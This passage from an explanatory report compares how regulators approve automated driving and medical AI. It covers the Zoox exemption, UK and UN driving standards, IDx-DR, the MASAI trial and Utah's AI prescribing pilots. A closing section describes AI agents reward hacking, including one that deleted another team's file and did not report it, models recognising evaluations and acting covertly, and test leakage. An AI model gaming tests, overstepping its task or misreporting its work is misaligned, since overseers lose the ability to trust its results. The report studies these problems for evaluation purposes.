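| Lamps (108) | Lights the road and signals to others | Seeing in the dark, signaling at the right time |
| Brakes (135) | Stops the car when the driver presses the pedal | Deciding to brake, and early enough |
| Interior impact, crash protection (201, 208) | Protects everyone in the car | None, since this doesn't depend on who drives |

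NHTSA head Jonathan Morrison told Reuters that Zoox's systems "exceed the equivalent performance requirements of a compliant vehicle" (Carrier Management, 2026). That judgment is about equipment, and Axios' *Zoox's regulatory win is a win for Tesla, too* (2026) gives the example of whether the robotaxi stops in as short a distance as a car with a brake pedal. In the notice granting the exemption, which Axios quotes, NHTSA wrote that there are "no performance requirements" for an automated system that replaces a human driver, and that, when deciding on an exemption, it has "no authority to require a higher level of safety performance".

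The law compares Zoox's vehicle with one that meets every federal standard, and such a vehicle can run driving software that no standard covers. So NHTSA could hardly hold Zoox to a level of driving that it can't require of a converted ordinary car. One could argue that a vehicle's overall safety includes how well it drives, but no standard sets a level of driving that NHTSA could have used for the comparison.

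### Good brakes, late braking

At 45 miles an hour, a car covers 66 feet every second. Suppose its brakes can stop it in 85 feet. If the software recognizes a pedestrian one second later than an alert driver would, the car needs another 66 feet to stop, which is nearly 80% of its braking distance. A brake test gives 85 feet in both cases because it measures only the distance traveled after braking begins.

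Zoox recalled its whole fleet two weeks before NHTSA approved the exemption because the software might not detect heavy smoke, particularly at active emergencies. NHTSA acknowledged the recall on July 16 in *ADS Software May Fail to Detect and Respond to Heavy Smoke* (2026). A technician could test every brake, lamp and window without finding this fault.

The recall also shows that NHTSA has some power over driving. It can investigate a safety defect and press for a recall whether or not a standard covers it. From June 2025 through July 2026, its follow-up of reported crashes contributed to seven formal investigations and seven recalls, according to NHTSA's *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026). But this happens after the vehicles are on the road, and crash reports miss some of the failures that matter, such as a robotaxi blocking a fire engine without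 hitting anything. On July 8, Morrison wrote to developers about a "clear pattern" of driverless vehicles interfering with police and other emergency workers.

For Zoox, NHTSA dealt with the driving through conditions. The law lets it attach terms to an exemption, and it now puts the detailed ones in an "operational authorization" that it can change as the technology develops. Baker Donelson's *NHTSA Signals Flexible Approach to AV Regulation* lists the main ones for Zoox:

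- Trained remote assistants must be available at all times.
- The robotaxis may not operate in adverse weather or carry children under eight without an older companion.
- Zoox must disclose major software and hardware releases.
- It must report every month on events such as lane departures, traffic citations and the times the driving system disengaged.
- It must report incidents within set periods, with crash data and video.
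- NHTSA can change, suspend or revoke the authorization, and can order the whole fleet to stop if it finds an imminent risk.

Zoox must also publish maps of where it operates and cannot sell the vehicles to the public. These conditions are stricter than any that FMCSA attached to Aurora's beacons, and NHTSA should learn more from the monthly reports than it would from crash counts.

Oddly, the federal government watches Zoox's driving more closely than that of a company that adds software to an ordinary car, because Zoox also left out the brake pedal. That leverage may not last. NHTSA is revising all eight standards, and once it finishes, exemptions "may no longer be necessary", according to its *Trump's Transportation Department Cuts Red Tape to Safely Fast-Track Automated Vehicle Innovation*. It has already proposed dropping the wiper and defroster requirements for vehicles without manual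 controls. The change makes sense because software doesn't need a clean windshield, but those requirements ensured that the driver could see in bad weather, and the proposal doesn't require the same of the sensors. Once Zoox no longer needs an exemption, the condition that keeps its robotaxis off the road in bad weather would presumably lapse too.

Tesla has begun producing its Cybercab, which also lacks human controls, without applying for an exemption. Rob Grant, a former executive at Cruise, Aurora and Lyft, told Axios that NHTSA's statement would make it easier for Tesla to self-certify the Cybercab, since driving performance is "not a central consideration" in meeting the standards.

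Commenters on Zoox's application disagreed about whether an exemption was the right tool. The R Street Institute, a think tank, supported it because the standards assume a human operator. The TTD, the labor federation that also opposed the truck beacons, said the request went far beyond the narrow exceptions the law allows. Cathy Chase of Advocates for Highway Safety told Axios that "there's no evidence yet" that automated vehicles are safe. Waymo's crash record contradicts that as a general claim but is not evidence about Zoox.

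### Britain's careful and competent driver

Great Britain has chosen to assess how a vehicle drives before it goes on sale or into service. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the transport secretary may authorize a vehicle only if it can drive itself "safely and legally". A statement of safety principles will guide that decision. The government must write those principles with the aim that authorized vehicles will be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers and that their use will make roads safer overall.

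Automated vehicles can crash less often per mile than average drivers and still increase the total number of crashes. Take made-up rates of 1.45 crashes per million miles for average drivers and 1.00 for unimpaired ones, and suppose automated vehicles match the unimpaired drivers. If they replace 100 million miles of average driving, crashes fall from 145 to 100. If cheap rides also add 50 million miles of new traffic, the total rises to 150, five more than before the vehicles were introduced.

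British law already judges human drivers against the standard of a careful and competent driver. The Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026) describes how the government came to apply that standard to automated vehicles. The Law Commissions, which advise on law reform, had consulted on three comparators: a competent and careful driver, a driver who never causes an accident through their own fault, and the average driver, whom the vehicle would have to outperform. Everyone who replied thought automated vehicles should be safer than human drivers in general, but beyond that they disagreed. When an earlier government proposed "competent and careful", 56% of respondents were in favor and 39% against.

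Some critics consider the standard too low for a machine that never gets tired or drunk. The department rejected a higher one because nobody has defined it, because it would go beyond the international rules, and because delay would postpone any safety gain. The last two reasons are reasonable, but the lack of a definition is almost as much of a problem for the careful and competent driver, whose crash rate nobody can calculate.

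The department avoids this problem by describing how such a driver behaves. Its draft groups the behaviors under five themes:

- vehicle control
- anticipating, noticing and reacting to hazards
- obeying traffic rules
- interacting with other road users
- adapting to road conditions

The agencies that run driving tests and approve vehicles have already adapted the framework that driving examiners use, which was first used to judge commercial pilots. The adapted version adds principles that apply only to automated vehicles, such as staying within the area and conditions for which they are authorized. Dutch officials are considering a similar approach for automated lane keeping. They define a careful and competent driver as someone good enough to enter the training program for driving examiners.

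Judging a vehicle by how it drives is closer to how people think about good driving. In six public workshops that the department commissioned, participants described careful driving by what a driver does and seldom by crash statistics. This standard also lets an assessor examine the driving before anyone is hurt. The department also reasons that vehicles showing these behaviors will collectively be as safe as careful and competent drivers, which will make roads safer, but it offers no evidence beyond the general plausibility of the behaviors. The weakness of using a license test for a machine is that software could handle every hazard an examiner thinks of and still fail on one that no examiner thought of.

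The Act does require a check on results. The transport secretary must assess the automated fleet's performance every year, a regulator can demand data and impose sanctions, and independent investigators can examine incidents. The statement is still a draft. It has ten principles, according to CMS's *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*, and public consultation on them closed on September 9, 2026. The government plans a separate consultation on the details of authorization.

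### The UN regulation and the safety case

The UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations adopted the first international rules for fully driverless vehicles on June 24, 2026, in two texts (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). The first, UN Regulation No. 185, is for countries that approve vehicles before sale and generally accept each other's approvals, including the UK and EU members. The British government expected it to take effect in early 2027. The second, a global technical regulation that the US voted for, has no effect in a country until that country writes its own rule.

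The draft that went to the vote requires an automated driver to be free from unreasonable risk and to perform at least as well as a competent and careful human driver, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*. The regulation doesn't express this standard as a crash rate. According to GlobalAutoRegs, Japan's representative explained that the drafts rely more on management systems, safety cases and in-service monitoring than on strict pass/fail tests.

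A manufacturer first needs an audited safety management system, the procedures it uses to find and control hazards throughout the product's life. It must then test the driving in simulation, on a track and on real roads, and show that its simulations are credible. The results go into a safety case. After approval, the manufacturer must monitor the vehicles and report on their performance.

A safety case starts with a broad claim and divides it into narrower ones until each is small enough to support with evidence. Suppose a robotaxi developer claims that its vehicles are safe around fires. It might divide this into three claims: the sensors detect smoke by day and by night, the software then stops or turns back, and a remote assistant can move the vehicle out of a fire engine's way. It would support the first claim with recordings from real roads and results from tests with staged smoke.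 A reviewer who found only daytime evidence would know that half the claim had no support. The approval of the 787's batteries lacked this kind of link between claims and evidence.

The reviewer still depends on the developer's list of claims. If nobody at the company thinks of smoke, the safety case won't mention it and may look complete anyway. The IMO gives ship designers the same warning about hazards they leave out. Monitoring after approval is meant to catch such gaps, but it may not reveal one until a vehicle drives into a fire.

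The approach also requires a capable reviewer. A brake test gives the same result in any country, but two authorities could reasonably disagree about whether a safety case is convincing. When Switzerland asked during the drafting whether the competence requirements for authorities also apply to countries that accept another country's approval, the UK's representative answered that they apply only to the authority that grants it, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). One country's weak review could therefore put a vehicle on other countries' roads. When the rules were adopted, officials were still drafting guidance on what evidence to expect. China plans to add more detailed requirements. The FIA's *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026) describes the rules as a beginning rather than "the definitive validation of this technology".

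### Can the US write a driving test for software?

In March 2026, NHTSA announced a rulemaking on standards for the driving itself, which it calls national competency standards. The government's July agenda lists an advance notice on assessing the performance of driving systems, according to Venable's *The On-Ramp* (2026). Agencies typically use an advance notice to ask questions before they propose a rule. On July 30, the day it announced the Zoox exemption, NHTSA announced a three-year, $5 million consortium with an affiliate of SAE International to gather data for the standards.

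Morrison expects the first standards by the end of the Trump administration, in January 2029. The consortium's three-year project would run until about mid-2029, so NHTSA would have to write the standards before it ends. Zoox's exemption expires in July 2028. If Zoox still needs one then, NHTSA may have to decide on it again without a standard for driving.

The main obstacle is legal, because a federal vehicle standard must be practicable and "stated in objective terms". NHTSA adds that the test procedures must be objective too. In a 1972 case that Chrysler brought, a federal appeals court held that objectivity requires a compliance test to be able to give identical results when someone repeats it under identical conditions. US manufacturers certify their own vehicles, so they need to know in advance whether a vehicle passes.

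Neither "as safe as a careful and competent driver" nor a safety case that an official finds persuasive would meet that requirement. NHTSA could instead specify test scenarios. For example, a dummy pedestrian might step out a set distance ahead of a car traveling at a set speed, and the car would have to stop without touching it. Such a test is fair, repeatable and easy to enforce, but it covers only one situation. A few dozen of these tests could screen out incompetent systems but would not show that the rest drive well overall. The British and UN approaches can cover more of the driving, but they rely on an official's judgment.

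A House committee's draft of the BUILD 250 Act, released in May 2026, would require a safety case showing that an automated truck is at least as safe as a comparable one with a human driver. Efforts in Congress appear to have stalled, according to Baker Donelson. NHTSA already invites companies that seek exemptions to submit a safety case, but a company that doesn't need an exemption has no reason to apply.

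### The methods that remain

All of these approaches aim at a result, but each also prescribes some of the means. The UN regulation prescribes how manufacturers organize their safety work, regardless of their vehicles' crash record. The British approach requires vehicles to obey traffic law, which is largely a set of methods. For example, a driver must stop at a red light even when the crossing is visibly empty.

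There is a good reason to keep requiring machines to obey traffic law on roads they share with people. Other drivers and pedestrians plan their movements assuming that cars will stop at red lights. A vehicle that decided for itself when it was safe to go might rarely hit anything, yet make traffic less predictable for everyone around it. But legal driving and careful driving sometimes conflict, as when a careful driver pulls onto the sidewalk to let an ambulance through, which can be an offense. A machine that must drive both safely and legally needs some guidance on which matters more.

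NHTSA's conditions for Zoox bring back a person by requiring remote assistants to be on duty at all times. Carrier Management reports that they must be in the US. Under SAE International's definitions, a remote assistant gives information or advice to a vehicle that continues to drive itself, whereas a remote driver steers and brakes from a distance. Like the rule requiring a second pilot, the condition specifies who must be available but not how well the arrangement has to work. How much safety it adds depends on how quickly an assistant can respond when a robotaxi stops in front of a fire engine.

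The ban on young children riding alone probably exists because no driver is there to notice a seven-year-old who has unbuckled, feels sick or tries to get out in traffic. Neither the vehicle standards nor the driving test ever covered that part of a taxi driver's work.

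## What do medical regulators ask of AI that does a clinician's work?

Regulators can certify AI on outcome more directly in medicine than in driving, because missed diagnoses are easier to count than fatal crashes. Researchers can recruit enough patients to include many cases of a disease, and check each of the AI's answers against a more thorough examination of the same person.

The US splits oversight of medicine much as it splits oversight of driving. The FDA judges devices, and the states license the people who diagnose and prescribe. Software that makes a clinician's decisions may need permission from either.

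### An eye exam without an eye doctor

Diabetes can damage the retina. Treatment works best early, but fewer than half of patients have their eyes examined as often as doctors recommend. In April 2018 the FDA authorized IDx-DR, the first medical AI system that could make a diagnosis without a clinician interpreting the images. Staff at an ordinary doctor's office photograph the retinas, and within seconds the software reports whether the patient has more than mild disease and should see a specialist.

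*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) describes the trial behind the decision. It enrolled 900 people with diabetes and no known eye disease at ten primary care sites. Office staff who had never photographed an eye took the pictures after four hours of training. Certified photographers then took wider, stereoscopic pictures of the same eyes, and three expert readers at a center in Wisconsin graded them without seeing the AI's answers. The maker of IDx-DR paid for the trial, so an outside firm locked the software beforehand and kept the results from the company until the end.

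The company had to show with 97.5% confidence that its system beat two preset minimums, one for sensitivity (the share of people with the disease whom the system flags) and one for specificity (the share of people without it whom the system clears).

| | Floor to beat | Target | Result (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 75% | 85% | 87.2% (81.8 to 91.2%) |
| Specificity | 77.5% | 82.5% | 90.7% (88.3 to 92.7%) |

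The system easily exceeded both minimums, though its true sensitivity could be slightly below the 85% target. These figures cover the 819 participants with usable results. Partway through the trial, the researchers began seeking out people with poorly controlled diabetes to find enough cases. Of the 500 people they recruited without this targeting, 97 had the disease. At that rate, IDx-DR would find about 169 of the 194 cases in 1,000 patients and send about 75 people to a specialist unnecessarily. The cases it missed in the trial were mostly milder. It flagged 37 of the 38 people whose photographs showed sight-threatening disease.

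### Why wasn't the standard "as good as a specialist"?

No ophthalmologist examined the participants in the ordinary way, so the trial can't show directly whether IDx-DR matches one. Abràmoff and colleagues cite earlier studies in which ophthalmologists found 33%, 34% or 73% of cases, judged by the same grading scale. Those studies had different patients, but they suggest that requiring the AI to match the average specialist could have set a bar below 75%. But the AI missed about one in eight of the cases that expert readers identified from better pictures.

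A fixed minimum also prevents the gradual decline that can happen when a regulator compares each device only with its predecessor, as in the "substantially equivalent" test for hip implants. But somebody has to choose that minimum. Abràmoff and colleagues explain their targets only by expected enrollment and regulatory requirements, and don't say how many missed cases patients would accept.

For many patients, the realistic alternative to AI screening is no exam. Suppose 100 people have the disease, half see an ophthalmologist, and the ophthalmologist finds 73% of the cases among those 50, or about 37 people. If their primary care offices screened all 100 with IDx-DR, it would flag about 87. Most of the gain comes from reaching more people, and it depends on whether those people then go to a specialist, which the trial didn't test.

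### One radiologist instead of two

The evidence is stronger for breast cancer screening, where a randomized trial in Sweden, MASAI, compared AI with existing practice. Two radiologists normally read each mammogram in the Swedish program. The trial assigned 105,934 women either to that arrangement or to one in which software scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. One radiologist read mammograms scoring 1 to 9, and two read those scoring 10.

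The researchers first checked whether the new arrangement was safe. *Augmentation or erosion* reports that among the first 80,033 women, they found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 with AI and 5.1 without, a difference just short of statistical significance. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* reports a larger difference in the full trial. Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026) present the last results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. These results concern interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screening rounds after a mammogram that led to no diagnosis.

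| | With AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of all these cancers found at screening | About 80% | About 74% |
| Reading workload | 44% lower | – |

Specificity was 98.5% in both groups, so detecting the extra cancers did not cause more false alarms. The reduction in work is close to the maximum for such a design, since dropping the second reader for every woman would halve it.

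HealthDay (2026) reported that AI support was non-inferior on the trial's main measure, the interval cancer rate. The rates imply about 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without, a ratio of 0.88 with a 95% interval of 0.65 to 1.18. That range includes a rate up to 18% higher with AI, so the result would not have met a 10% non-inferiority margin.

Interval cancers are also an imprecise measure of missed cancers, because some tumors grow too fast for any reader to have caught them. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*, Subelack, Morant and colleagues (2025) had radiologists re-examine the earlier mammograms of 119 Swiss women with interval cancers. The radiologists found no sign of cancer in 69% of them. If the same were true in Sweden, an 18% rise in interval cancers would mean a rise of nearly 60% in the ones a reader could have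 caught. The best estimate was a fall, so this is a reason to want more data and doesn't show that the AI arrangement is dangerous.

Screening with AI support found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women but prevented only about 0.2 interval cancers. Most of the other extra cancers would presumably have been found at a later screening, or never. Finding a cancer that would never have caused trouble exposes a woman to unnecessary treatment. The European panel thinks the benefit is real because most of the extra cancers were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* also reports that fewer of the interval cancers in the AI group were advanced or aggressive. Results from the next screening round would help show whether the extra cancers were found earlier, because earlier detection should leave fewer cancers to find then.

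### Does the trial support removing one reader, both or neither?

The trial supports removing the second radiologist when the software gives a mammogram a low or middling score. A radiologist still read every mammogram, so the trial isn't evidence for removing both.

Other evidence suggests that removing both readers at the same cutoff would be a mistake. MASAI used version 1.7 of its software. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*, a retrospective study, reports that this version gave the top score of 10 to 87.1% of the cancers that screening had found. A program that let the software clear everything below 10 would have missed the other 13%. Version 2.1 gave the top score to 93.5%, which would halve the misses. A lower cutoff would reduce them further. Perhaps software could safely clear the lowest scores alone, but a trial would have to test that.

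Another option is to keep both radiologists and add AI. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes an earlier Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, in which this arrangement did better than the usual reading. But adding AI this way saves no labor, and many programs are short of radiologists.

In the US, by contrast, the Mammography Quality Standards Act of 1992 and its regulations set a method standard, much like the schedule for visual track inspections. They require a qualified physician to interpret every mammogram. A new reader must have interpreted 240 mammograms under supervision, and must then interpret at least 960 every two years. Clinics must follow up positive results and compare them with biopsies, but the rules set no minimum share of cancers that a reader must find.

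The MASAI trial gives no reason to drop the American rule, because at least one radiologist read each mammogram in the trial. In the US, one radiologist usually reads each screening mammogram, so removing a reader would leave none. The trial is evidence against rules that fix the number of readers at two, as Germany's screening program does, according to *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*.

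### Utah lets AI prescribe

Some states have banned AI therapy, but Utah has let AI prescribe drugs. Its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can suspend enforcement of state licensing rules, usually for a year, for a company that submits a safety plan.

Doctronic, a health technology company, began renewing prescriptions this way in January 2026. A patient proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle, and the software checks a prescription database. It then asks about side effects, allergies, other drugs and recent tests, and either approves the renewal or passes the case to a physician. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) lists 192 drugs that the software may renew, none of them controlled substances. The software may not start a patient on a drug or change a treatment plan.

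In October, Nolla Health went further with a pilot in which AI issues first-time prescriptions for mild to moderate acne, limited to topical treatments. Bruce (2026) reported in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* that physicians would review the AI's work in three stages, as Doctronic's physicians do.

| What physicians review | Doctronic | Nolla |
|---|---|---|
| Every prescription, before the pharmacy receives it | First 250 patients | First 100 patients |
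| Every prescription, afterward | Next 1,000 patients | Up to the 500th patient |
| A sample | 5 to 10% each month | A weekly sample |

Aviation regulators extended twin-engine flights over the ocean in similar steps, but set a numerical limit on engine shutdowns at each one. Doctronic's agreement lists what to measure, such as how often physicians agree with the AI, but sets no figure the AI has to reach. The state can therefore decide what counts as safe enough after seeing the results, which the IDx-DR trial was designed to prevent.

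The early stages are also too short to reliably reveal rare errors. If the AI makes a dangerous mistake for one patient in 1,000, the chance of seeing no such mistake is 78% among Doctronic's first 250 patients and 29% among all 1,250. For Nolla, it is 90% among the first 100 patients and 61% among the first 500. Once physicians check only a sample of 5 to 10%, they will see at most about one dangerous mistake in ten, and only after the patient has the drug.

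### What the first five months showed

In May, Utah published results from the first five months of its pilot with Doctronic. Out of every 100 prescription renewal requests, the AI recommended approving about 72. The reviewing physician agreed with about 66 of these and wanted more information on the other six. After a second physician reviewed those six, about two remained that neither would approve. The AI passed the remaining 28 requests to a physician, who thought it had been too cautious in about nine, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*.

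This is a reasonable start, and the AI mostly erred in the safer direction. But the sample was small, probably no more than 250 patients, because the pilot was still in its first stage after seven months (Fierce Healthcare, *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*). The reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, though the state has since ordered an independent evaluation. State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, reports that reviewers agreed with the AI as often as with each other.

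Physicians' agreement with the AI is a weak surrogate for safety here because they judged each case from the information the AI had gathered. If it never asked about a new symptom, they had no basis for disagreeing. A better test would have some physicians interview the patient themselves and decide before seeing the AI's recommendation.

After three months, the state said that nobody had reported a serious safety incident and that there was not yet robust evidence of benefit. An outside team's security test had found ways a determined user might exploit the system, but the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy judged harm to typical users unlikely.

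### What doctors object to

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state in April to suspend the Doctronic pilot immediately. It had learned of the agreement only after the system was live, and argued that every refill requires clinical judgment about doses, side effects and whether the drug still works. The state refused the next day. Officials replied in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that a physician was still reviewing every decision. That answers the objection only for the first stage, because the pilot is meant to end that review.

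The two sides used different standards of comparison. The board described what a refill should involve, while Doctronic pointed out in its proposal that clinicians often renew prescriptions without any contact with the patient. Asking about side effects and interactions may well be safer than renewing without contact, but still fall short of what a careful physician who knows the patient would do. When the state considered requiring access to patients' health records, its *Policy Memorandum* (2026) likewise weighed the benefits against the information clinicians usually have when they renew a drug. The state has since tightened its requirements on records.

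The American College of Physicians (2026), which represents internists, wrote in June that agreement rates alone can't show that the AI is safe to work independently. It asked for independent, peer-reviewed evidence, including on whether the system misses clinically significant problems. It also warned of automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer's recommendation too readily. Automation bias would inflate the pilot's agreement rate, because a physician who defers to the AI is counted as agreeing with it.

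Physicians have a professional stake in who may prescribe, but Michelle Mello, a Stanford health law scholar, raised two concerns that don't depend on it. TechTarget reports that she found Doctronic's accountability for injuries unclear and warned of "scope creep", in which a vendor changes an accepted system without fresh scrutiny. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's later agreement with Nolla, *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), addresses part of the first concern by forbidding Nolla to use its terms of service to escape liability for harm.

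Companies are already looking to expand what their AI systems do. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the system had been too cautious and that the company could "tune the system" to approve more renewals. Physicians would have to review the new version afresh, because the first stage measured the cautious one. Doctronic also hopes to add injectable drugs, and Nolla's medical adviser said in KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* that the company is exploring birth control.

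### What a good trial can still miss

Rare harms are hard to measure even in a well-run trial. IDx-DR flagged 37 of 38 people with sight-threatening disease, but with so few cases the true miss rate could be as high as one in seven.

Patients may also differ from those in the trial. The IDx-DR researchers excluded people who already had symptoms such as persistent vision loss, and only 12 of the 819 people they analyzed were Asian. Of the 73 people whose results they could not analyze, 48% had cloudy lenses or lenses that readers couldn't grade, compared with 10% of the rest. A clinic with many elderly patients, who are more likely to have cloudy lenses, would probably get more unusable photographs than the trial did.

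Abràmoff and colleagues built IDx-DR to look for the signs that doctors use, such as small hemorrhages, and argue that these signs look the same in people of every race. If they are right, the system's method is a reason to expect similar accuracy in groups the trial barely included, but accuracy data from those groups would be better evidence.

Trials also tend to ignore findings outside the question the AI answers. In the IDx-DR trial, the system did not flag six of the 11 participants with an enlarged optic cup, a possible sign of glaucoma, or 13 of the 26 with possible signs of macular degeneration. The software was never meant to find either disease, but a specialist might have noticed them. Someone who would otherwise have had no exam loses nothing, but a patient who skips a specialist visit because the AI found no retinopathy may miss an early diagnosis.

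Prescription renewals carry the same risk. The American College of Physicians notes that a refill request can alert a doctor that a patient is getting worse. Utah has kept part of that safeguard by limiting how many times Doctronic may renew a drug before the patient must see a clinician, in person or by video.

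## Can an AI system pass the test without doing the job?

A trial of a medical AI is useful to a regulator only if the system will treat later patients as it treated the ones in the trial. Every other outcome standard also assumes that behavior under test predicts behavior in use. In the best-known case of a company deliberately violating that assumption, Volkswagen built diesel cars that behaved differently in emissions tests than on the road.

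### Cars that recognized the emissions test

US regulators found that Volkswagen diesels from model years 2009 to 2015 contained software that detected the official emissions test and switched the full emissions controls on only during it. According to the violation notice quoted in Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests*, the software used the position of the steering wheel, the car's speed, how long the engine had been running and the air pressure. These clues work because the test runs the car on rollers in a fixed speed pattern, with nobody steering. In normal driving, the cars emitted nitrogen oxides at up to 40 times the legal limit, according to *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*, a statement from California's air regulator. About 590,000 US vehicles, including some larger Audis and Porsches, had such software, according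 to the US Environmental Protection Agency's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*.

The study that exposed the cheating began as an attempt by the International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, to show European lawmakers that diesels could run cleanly, according to a timeline by CAFEE (2019), the engine research center at West Virginia University that did the work. For *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States*, Thompson, Carder and colleagues (2014) fitted portable instruments to three diesel cars and drove them through Californian cities, along highways and up mountains. One car exceeded the emissions limit by a factor of 15 to 35 and another by a factor of 5 to 20, even though the engines were already warm, which normally makes a car cleaner. On the rollers in California's laboratory, the same two cars emitted about half the limit or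 less. The third car mostly met the limit on the road too. The study identifies the cars only by letter, but the two that exceeded the limit on the road were Volkswagens, according to WVU Today (2015).

The EPA already retested some cars after sale, but only a few dozen a year and in its own laboratory, where the software would have recognized the test again. Monitoring that repeats the approval test can miss the same problems.

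After Volkswagen admitted cheating on emissions tests, EPA (2015) told manufacturers that it might test any car using any driving pattern the car could reasonably meet in normal use. Christopher Grundler, who ran the EPA's vehicle office, would not describe the new tests and told reporters that manufacturers "don't need to know," according to Good Morning America. NHTSA could not easily keep a driving test for software secret, because manufacturers certify their own vehicles and have to know what is in the standard.

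### Meeting the measure but not its purpose

Volkswagen's deception was deliberate, but an AI system can learn to do something similar without anyone intending it. Developers train systems partly by rewarding success on some measure, and a shortcut that satisfies the measure earns the same reward as doing the work. Researchers call exploiting such shortcuts reward hacking.

In December 2026, Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models for safety, published rates of such cheating in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. Each model's rate is the share of runs in which it cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reported that the rates ranged from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. In one case, an agent had to free up space in storage that several software teams shared. It deleted a large file that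 another team was still using, then finished without reporting what it had done. Anyone who checked only the free space would have passed it.

The rates depend on the scenarios Gray Swan chose and come from computer tasks, so they can't predict how often an AI would cheat while renewing prescriptions or inspecting track. Gray Swan also sells private evaluations to AI developers, although it says it pays for the public ones itself. Still, the differences between models are too large to be due to chance.

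Cheating can greatly inflate a pass rate. In *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026), 22 models attempted 23 hacking tasks, and auditors examined each attempt. The models passed 41.5% of the tasks but solved only 26.1% without cheating, so more than a third of the passes involved cheating. Some models looked up published solutions, which would be sensible in many real jobs but doesn't show how a model would handle a weakness that nobody has written about.

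Kouremetis also tried telling the models not to cheat. The strictest instructions, which listed the forbidden behaviors and threatened automatic failure, cut the rate of cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%. But four models cheated more often after being warned, and the remaining cheating shifted from searching the web to probing the test's own computers. Reading through the attempts worked better than relying on the instruction. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) found much the same in programming tasks, where an AI judge that read the code was very good at catching clear cases of cheating and extra hidden tests added little.

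### Can a model tell that it is being tested?

Language models are fairly good at recognizing tests. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models a mixture of 746 records, some from safety and ability tests and some from real use, and asked which came from tests. They scored each model by the chance that it would rate a random test record as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing scores 0.5 and perfect recognition scores 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. Within each of the three families of closed commercial models, the newest did best.

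This measures whether models can recognize a test when asked. Whether they act on that knowledge is less clear. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, describes experiments in which researchers deleted a model's written remarks about being tested and saw it act covertly more often. When they inserted such remarks, it did so less often. But according to *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), Knecht and colleagues found at most small effects when they tried this on models that anyone can download. Li and colleagues point out that a model might also behave worse if it takes its surroundings for a simulation, because it concludes that its actions have no consequences.

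In at least one case, this problem has already deprived regulators of an outside assessment, their usual source of evidence. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) reports that an outside evaluator declined to issue an assessment of a leading model because the model remarked so often that it was being tested.

All of this evidence concerns language models. A program like IDx-DR, which grades photographs of one retina at a time, has little way to tell a trial patient from any other. The worry is greater for AI agents that read instructions, plan and act, the kind that would replace an office worker or a dispatcher. Regulators have good reason to draw tests for these agents from real work, and to keep checking them after approval in ways that don't look like a test.

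### Test questions in the training data

A system can also pass because it has already seen the answers. SWE-bench Verified was for some time the standard benchmark for AI programming. Its problems came from real bugs in public software projects, so the human solutions were online, where AI developers collect training data. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026), OpenAI said in February 2026 that the benchmark had lost its value. Models had seen some of the problems in training, and many of the tests OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions.

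Leakage of test questions into training data can reverse the ranking of two systems. Suppose system A can solve 50% of new problems, but its training data included 30% of the test questions and it gets all of those right. It scores 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 65%. System B can solve 60% of new problems and had none of the test in its training data, so it scores 60%. A regulator that required 62% would approve the weaker system and reject the stronger one.

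Descriptions of a test can leak into training data, just as its answers can. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* cites research suggesting that models that learn about safety tests in training may then score as safer, even if they never mention being tested. *Evaluation Awareness as a Threat to External Validity in AI Evaluations* therefore recommends limiting how much information about tests goes into training.

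The obvious remedy is to keep the test secret and change it often, and Gray Swan keeps its test items private for this reason. But a developer that fails a secret test can't check whether the test was wrong. OpenAI found the faulty tests in SWE-bench Verified because it could examine them. One compromise would be to publish each set of questions after using it and write new ones for the next applicant. For a medical AI, the simplest way to get unseen test cases is to enroll new patients after an outside firm has locked the software, as the IDx-DR trial did.

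### What happens after an update?

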